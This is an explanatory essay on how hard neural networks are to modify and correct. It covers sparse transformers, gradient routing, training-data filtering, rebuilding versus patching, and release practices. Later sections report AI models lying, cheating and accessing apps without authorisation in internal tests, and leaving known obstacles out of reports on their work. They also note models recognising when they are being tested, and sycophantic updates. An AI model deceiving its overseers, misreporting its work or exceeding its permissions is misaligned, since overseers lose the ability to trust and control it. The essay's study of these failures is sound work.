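Identical outputs can conceal this difference. Suppose that in one network, the widths of both eyes equal a single weight w, which is 2. In another, the left width is a + b and the right width is 3a − b, with a and b both equal to 1. Both networks draw eyes 2 units wide. Raising w by 0.5 widens both eyes to 2.5, but raising a by 0.5 makes the left eye 2.5 wide and the right eye 3.5. To keep the second skull symmetrical, an engineer would have to raise a and b by the same amount, which she could not learn from the finished picture.

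The skull is a small counterexample to the capability claim, since two networks with the same behaviour differed greatly in how well they could be adjusted. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues mainly suspect that fracture comes from aiming at one fixed target. They say that training by gradient descent need not always produce it, and that evolutionary algorithms with a fixed target probably would too.

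Picbreeder's visitors had no such target and kept whichever altered versions of a picture they liked. This favored lines of networks whose altered versions still looked sensible, which may help explain the weight sweeps, since they measure something close to that. These networks are also an unusual case of heavy modification, because a long series of changes left them easy to change further.

### From a skull to a language model

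Kumar and colleagues treat the picture of a skull as an analogy for everything a language model knows, which is a large extrapolation. A network that draws one picture loses nothing by using separate mechanisms for the picture's left and right halves. But a language model has to handle an enormous variety of text with a limited number of weights, so it may gain a lot by reusing mechanisms. The Picbreeder networks also mixed functions such as sines and bell curves, which produce repetition and symmetry almost automatically.

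Some faults in language models look like fracture. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a sum when the question used "true" and rejected it when the question used "correct". About half of the sequential edits to Qwen3 8B failed when researchers rephrased the question, as one would expect if the model stored several copies of a fact and the edit changed only one. Either result could have other causes, such as overlap between the keys.

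Redundancy also appears in work on "hallucination neurons", a small set of neurons whose activity predicts that a model is making something up. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination in two small models. But in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with other features, and resampling the data noticeably changed which neurons were selected. An engineer who switched off the 22 neurons might leave others active that carry much the same information.

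Other findings suggest that models reuse components. In the sycophancy experiments, the same eight attention heads carried most of the influence of four different kinds of cue. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes thousands of neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B that support common computations, including grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons within one layer passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. No such group passed on the other prompts, but that could be because the computation spans several layers rather than because it is fractured.

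Language models therefore seem to contain both shared mechanisms and redundant ones. Nobody has an evolved language model to compare them with, so researchers cannot say how much of the redundancy is avoidable.

### Training a network to be more regular

If the objective is at fault, changing the objective should help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested this in November 2026 with what they call a unified factored organiser. It is a second network that learns to compress the first network's activations and reconstruct them. In simplified form, the first network minimises

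task loss + λ × ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is its activations, ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the weight of the added term. Regular activations are easier to compress, so the added loss favours them.

An organiser that had to compress two activations into a single number could learn to reconstruct them as equal. It would then reconstruct (2, 2) perfectly but would turn (3, 1) into (2, 2), with a squared error of 2. The first network could lower the added loss by making the two activations match, as long as it could still do its task. In a picture of a butterfly, this would favour neurons that respond to both wings in the same way.

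The researchers saw roughly this. They trained two networks by gradient descent to draw the same Picbreeder butterfly, one with the added loss and one without. The pictures were nearly identical, but the neurons in the network with the added loss followed the butterfly's symmetry and structure much better.

To get a result that didn't rely on judging pictures, the team also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later. The task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 is 100, which wraps around to 3. A small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, mastered its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new ones.

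That run already used weight decay, a standard method that continually shrinks the weights and is known to speed up grokking. With the organiser added, the median run needed about 12 times fewer steps, which would reduce 79,000 to roughly 6,400. Without weight decay in either network, the organiser reduced the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. Both figures include only the transformer's steps, not the work of training the organiser. The factor of 12 comes from the fastest version the team tried.

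These results are strong evidence against the gradient-descent claim in small networks. Gradient descent produced more regular internals when the loss rewarded them. The run without the organiser is also evidence against the claim, because its activations became highly regular too, although this took far longer. Both the loss and the training time are choices developers make when training a network.

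The evidence is much less informative about maintenance. A network that learns modular division sooner is not necessarily easier to correct, and the main experiments did not involve a long series of edits or rounds of fine-tuning. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull study, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

The method also may not suit language. Every answer in modular division follows from one rule, but the insurer simply chose its 60-day deadline. A loss that favours regularity might make such arbitrary facts harder to store. A direct test would train two language models that differ only in the added loss, apply the same fine-tuning, edits and unlearning to both, and compare the side effects. Until somebody runs this test, the practice claim remains unproven in large networks, though it is the best supported of the three claims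 in small ones.

### Old software is tangled too

Kumar and colleagues compare a fractured network to spaghetti code, with the same logic pasted into different files in slightly different forms. Programmers have written code like this for decades without gradient descent, so deep learning itself may not be to blame.

The travel insurer might also run a claims program from the 1990s in which the 30-day deadline appears in 14 places. If a programmer changes only 11 of them, the correct deadline can appear on one screen and the old one in a letter, which is much the same fault as an incomplete model edit creates. The program became tangled because each patch was cheaper than a redesign, and companies stack modifications on networks for the same reason.

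Deep learning does add difficulties of its own. The programmer can search for "30" and read the lines around each match. An article on reverse engineering in the Transformer Circuits Thread compares a network's weights to a program's binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and its neurons to variables in memory. By that comparison, the engineers are more like a programmer who has lost the source code. In one respect they are worse off, because the weights never had a human-written source that explained them. The training data explains where a behaviour came from, but not how the network carries it out.

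Programs also have boundaries between modules. If the module that prints addresses never uses the deadline, changing the deadline will not normally affect it. Fine-tuning a network to change one output can change others, because different outputs share weights. Old programs often have weak boundaries because many modules share the same data, but a programmer can usually find out which modules share it.

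In other respects a network is easier to work on. The insurer's engineers can correct it by training it on examples of the right answer, without finding the faulty mechanism, which no programmer can do with the claims program. They can also record every activation, alter any of them and run the same input again. Because a network's layers repeat the same few operations, a tool built for one layer often works on the others. A program from the 1990s, by contrast, may combine several languages and depend on a database that nobody will risk switching off.

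One wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a small random change to a network's weights usually makes little difference to its answers. This tolerance makes it possible to fine-tune, quantise and average networks. It also lets damage go unnoticed, because a damaged assistant can keep writing fluent letters that give the wrong deadline, without a crash to alert its owner.

Starting again may also take fewer people. To replace the claims program, programmers would have to rediscover decades of forgotten rules and rewrite them. But a developer that has kept its base model, data and training recipes can rebuild a network without the accumulated patches, in days for a model like Olmo 3. The insurer cannot do this for the model it downloaded, but it can go back to the original download and repeat its own changes if somebody recorded them.

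## Can networks be made easier to modify?

Developers can make networks easier to modify, but the designs that expose a network's workings most clearly have so far worked only in very small models. Filtering the training data has worked at larger scales, though it prevents only faults that somebody foresees. Better release practices work with any network, and a company can adopt them now.

### Forcing most weights to zero

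In an ordinary (dense) network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models, trained at OpenAI, in which most weights are exactly zero. Training starts with a dense network. After each step, only the largest weights in each matrix are kept and the rest are set to zero, with the number kept gradually falling. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. At that rate, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have about four nonzero weights per row on average.

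The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a Python string, which must match the single or double mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then writes a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

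The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An engineer changing the circuit would therefore have 32 other connections to check. A programmer gets a similar list by searching for every use of a constant, but there is no comparable list for a dense network.

A second circuit let the researchers predict a fault. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If it treated a list as nested when open brackets made up more than 15 per cent of the tokens, it would detect nesting with two open brackets in 10 tokens but miss it with two in 40. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability.

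This is good evidence that sparsity makes faults easier to diagnose, but weaker evidence that it makes them easier to correct, because the researchers did not repair the fault or compare the side effects of repairs in sparse and dense models. Harder tasks also produced less tidy circuits. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

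Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an equally capable dense one. If the travel insurer spends £1,000 a month on running its assistant, a sparse replacement would cost at least £100,000 a month. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

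They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar test with colons had a smaller effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

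*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in dense models. Both the sparse and dense models were small; one of the dense models, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million weights. If the result holds in larger networks, a comparison of two versions could list the changed weights and their purposes.

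### Giving knowledge a place of its own

A less drastic approach leaves the network dense but decides in advance where certain knowledge will go. Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In its simplest form, each training step changes weight i by

−η × mᵢ(x) × gᵢ(x),

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ(x) is the gradient on example x, and mᵢ(x) is a mask that developers set to 1 or 0 depending on the example's subject. A 0 prevents the example from changing that weight.

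Suppose a network's output is a + b, both weights start at 0, and the right output for a hazardous question is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally to 0.5, so deleting b still leaves half the answer. If a mask lets hazardous examples change only b, training leaves a at 0 and raises b to 1, so deleting b removes the whole answer.

Labels are never complete, but the method tolerates some gaps. Once the reserved weights have started to handle a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to train them as well. This is expected, because gradient descent favours units that are already active. The 2024 experiments used networks of up to about 0.7 billion weights.

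Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Their procedure switches off the reserved weights when the model trains on text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, confined biology knowledge to the reserved weights, and then deleted those weights. Fine-tuning took seven times as many steps to restore the lost knowledge as it did after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. When the data labels were imperfect, the new method also removed biology knowledge with less harm to other knowledge than data filtering did.

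In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues scaled modular training up to a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion weights. Each data owner can train an expert, a separate group of weights, on their own data without sharing it. Each expert trains alongside a frozen copy of a public model, which makes it compatible with experts it has never been combined with. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert without further training.

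With such a design, the insurer could keep what the assistant learned from customers' conversations in one expert. Removing that expert would certainly remove the former customer's records, because no other part of the model trained on them. But it would also remove everything the assistant had learned from the other conversations. The insurer could give each customer a separate expert, but this would be impractical with thousands of customers.

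All these methods require developers to choose the boundaries before training, so they only help with topics developers anticipate. Developers could easily think to reserve weights for biology or customer records, but they would not have known to do so for an unexpected topic such as goblins.

### Keeping a fault out of the training data

If a model never learns something, later fine-tuning or quantisation can't bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag pre-training documents that might be hazardous, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. Because most documents never reached the classifier, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

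The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This is a much stronger result for unwanted knowledge than those for unlearning.

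The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A company that connects such a model to a search engine therefore also needs to filter the search results.

Removing whole documents from training data also discards the harmless text in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This weakened the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to related abilities. It was also more effective on larger models. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

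Developers can add training data as well as remove it, which may help with behavioural faults. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misbehaving systems raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. The result is encouraging, but the models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the choices a model states in a test may not predict what it does as an agent over a long task.

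Any of these measures is expensive to correct. If a developer finds a gap in the filter after pre-training, it must either patch the model or repeat pre-training, which can take weeks. Filtering fine-tuning data is much cheaper. If the insurer had searched its 5,000 conversations for customers' names and claim numbers before training, it could have avoided unlearning. Goodfire's predictive data debugging extends this idea to preference data, which may teach the model an unwanted tendency rather than an unwanted fact.

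### Patching or rebuilding?

The insurer can still correct its mistake by deleting the former customer's records from the conversations and training a new adapter on the model it downloaded. If the original developer never had her records, this meets the strict definition of unlearning, because the new weights were never trained on them. If the engineers also correct the conversations that mention 30 days before retraining, they no longer need the edit to the deadline.

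Rebuilding becomes more attractive as patches accumulate. Suppose each patch costs £500 to make, and checking it against each earlier patch costs £100. The eighth patch then costs £1,200. If the engineers rebuild after seven patches and include all seven corrections in the new training data, each later patch needs seven fewer checks and costs £700 less. A rebuild that costs £6,000 would pay for itself after nine more patches. If most patches were independent and needed no joint checks, the rebuild might never pay for itself.

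How much training a developer must repeat depends on which stage caused the fault. If the mistake was in preference training, and the developer saved the weights from just before it, only that stage and the later ones need repeating. A mistake in pre-training can mean starting again. In either case the developer must repeat all the tests, because training involves chance and the new model may differ from the old one in ways nobody intended.

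The best controlled evidence for rebuilding comes from Goodfire, which repeated OLMo 2's preference training without some of the data and greatly reduced harmful responses. Anthropic took the same approach in a commercial model when it left a set of business-skills data out of Claude Opus 4.8, although it was training a new model rather than retraining the old one. The omission may have made the model somewhat less resistant to prompt injections.

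OpenAI, by contrast, used a prompt instruction in Codex to suppress GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins. That seems reasonable for a harmless habit.

A developer can withhold a version that has more serious faults. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers in internal tests.

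Because this version was withheld, users did not get a model that was expected to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but this isn't a documented case of rebuilding, since OpenAI did not mention going back to earlier weights in its September statement. The persistence and the unauthorised behaviour may also have been connected, because an agent that keeps trying after meeting an obstacle will sometimes try things it has no permission to do. If so, going back to an earlier version would remove both.

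### Release practices that need no new architecture

Engineers can rebuild a network only if someone recorded how it was made. For every change, the insurer's engineers should record the starting weights, the data, the settings, the order, the fault it was meant to correct and the test results. They should also keep a copy of the weights from each stage. Goodfire could trace and repair the fault in OLMo 2 because Ai2 had published this kind of material. No experiment has measured how much time good records save, so the evidence for them comes from cases like this one. Storage is the main expense of keeping them, and several other repairs are impossible without them.

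Behavioural regression tests, which ask each new version the same questions to find what has become worse, have more direct support. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as finding that its two new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem, but the tests did give OpenAI a chance to act.

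Developers should add tests as they discover new faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two tests of whether the model deceives users, one about coding and one about a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published five weeks later for an update to two related models, adds a test called Blocker Deception, which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). This test may be the source of OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

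More tests also mean more false alarms. If a team runs 40 independent tests and each has a 5 per cent chance of signalling a decline that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 per cent. The team can deal with this with little extra testing by repeating only the tests that signal a decline. A more serious problem is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better during tests can pass them all and still have a fault.

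Staged rollout, in which a new version goes to a small group first, can catch faults that no test covers. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, it has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 10,000 conversations, and would appear about 100 times in a full release with a million. But somebody has to recognise the fault when it appears, which did not happen in the trial of GPT-4o's sycophantic update.

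Some staged releases are instead meant to give potential victims time to prepare for a model that is good at hacking. OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could address security vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This is not evidence that small trials find faults in the model itself, so the case for staged rollout rests mostly on arithmetic and on exposing fewer people to a bad update.

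The experiments on composability are a good reason to test changes in combination, since pruning in the wrong order could weaken edits. A team with ten changes cannot test all 1,024 ways of including or omitting them. It can more easily build the complete system and ten others that each omit one change. Anthropic used this approach when it removed lines from Claude Code's prompt to measure their effects. A new version of a prompt takes seconds to make, but each new version of a model's weights may need its own training run.

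Even removing each new signal in turn can miss a cause. Suppose a reward signal favours honest answers over flattering ones by 0.3 points, and three new signals each favour flattery by 0.2. With all three, flattery leads by 0.3 points. Removing any one of them still leaves flattery ahead by 0.1, so no single signal appears to be the cause. The engineers would also have to start from the old system and add the signals one at a time. Flattery would then overtake honesty when they added the second.
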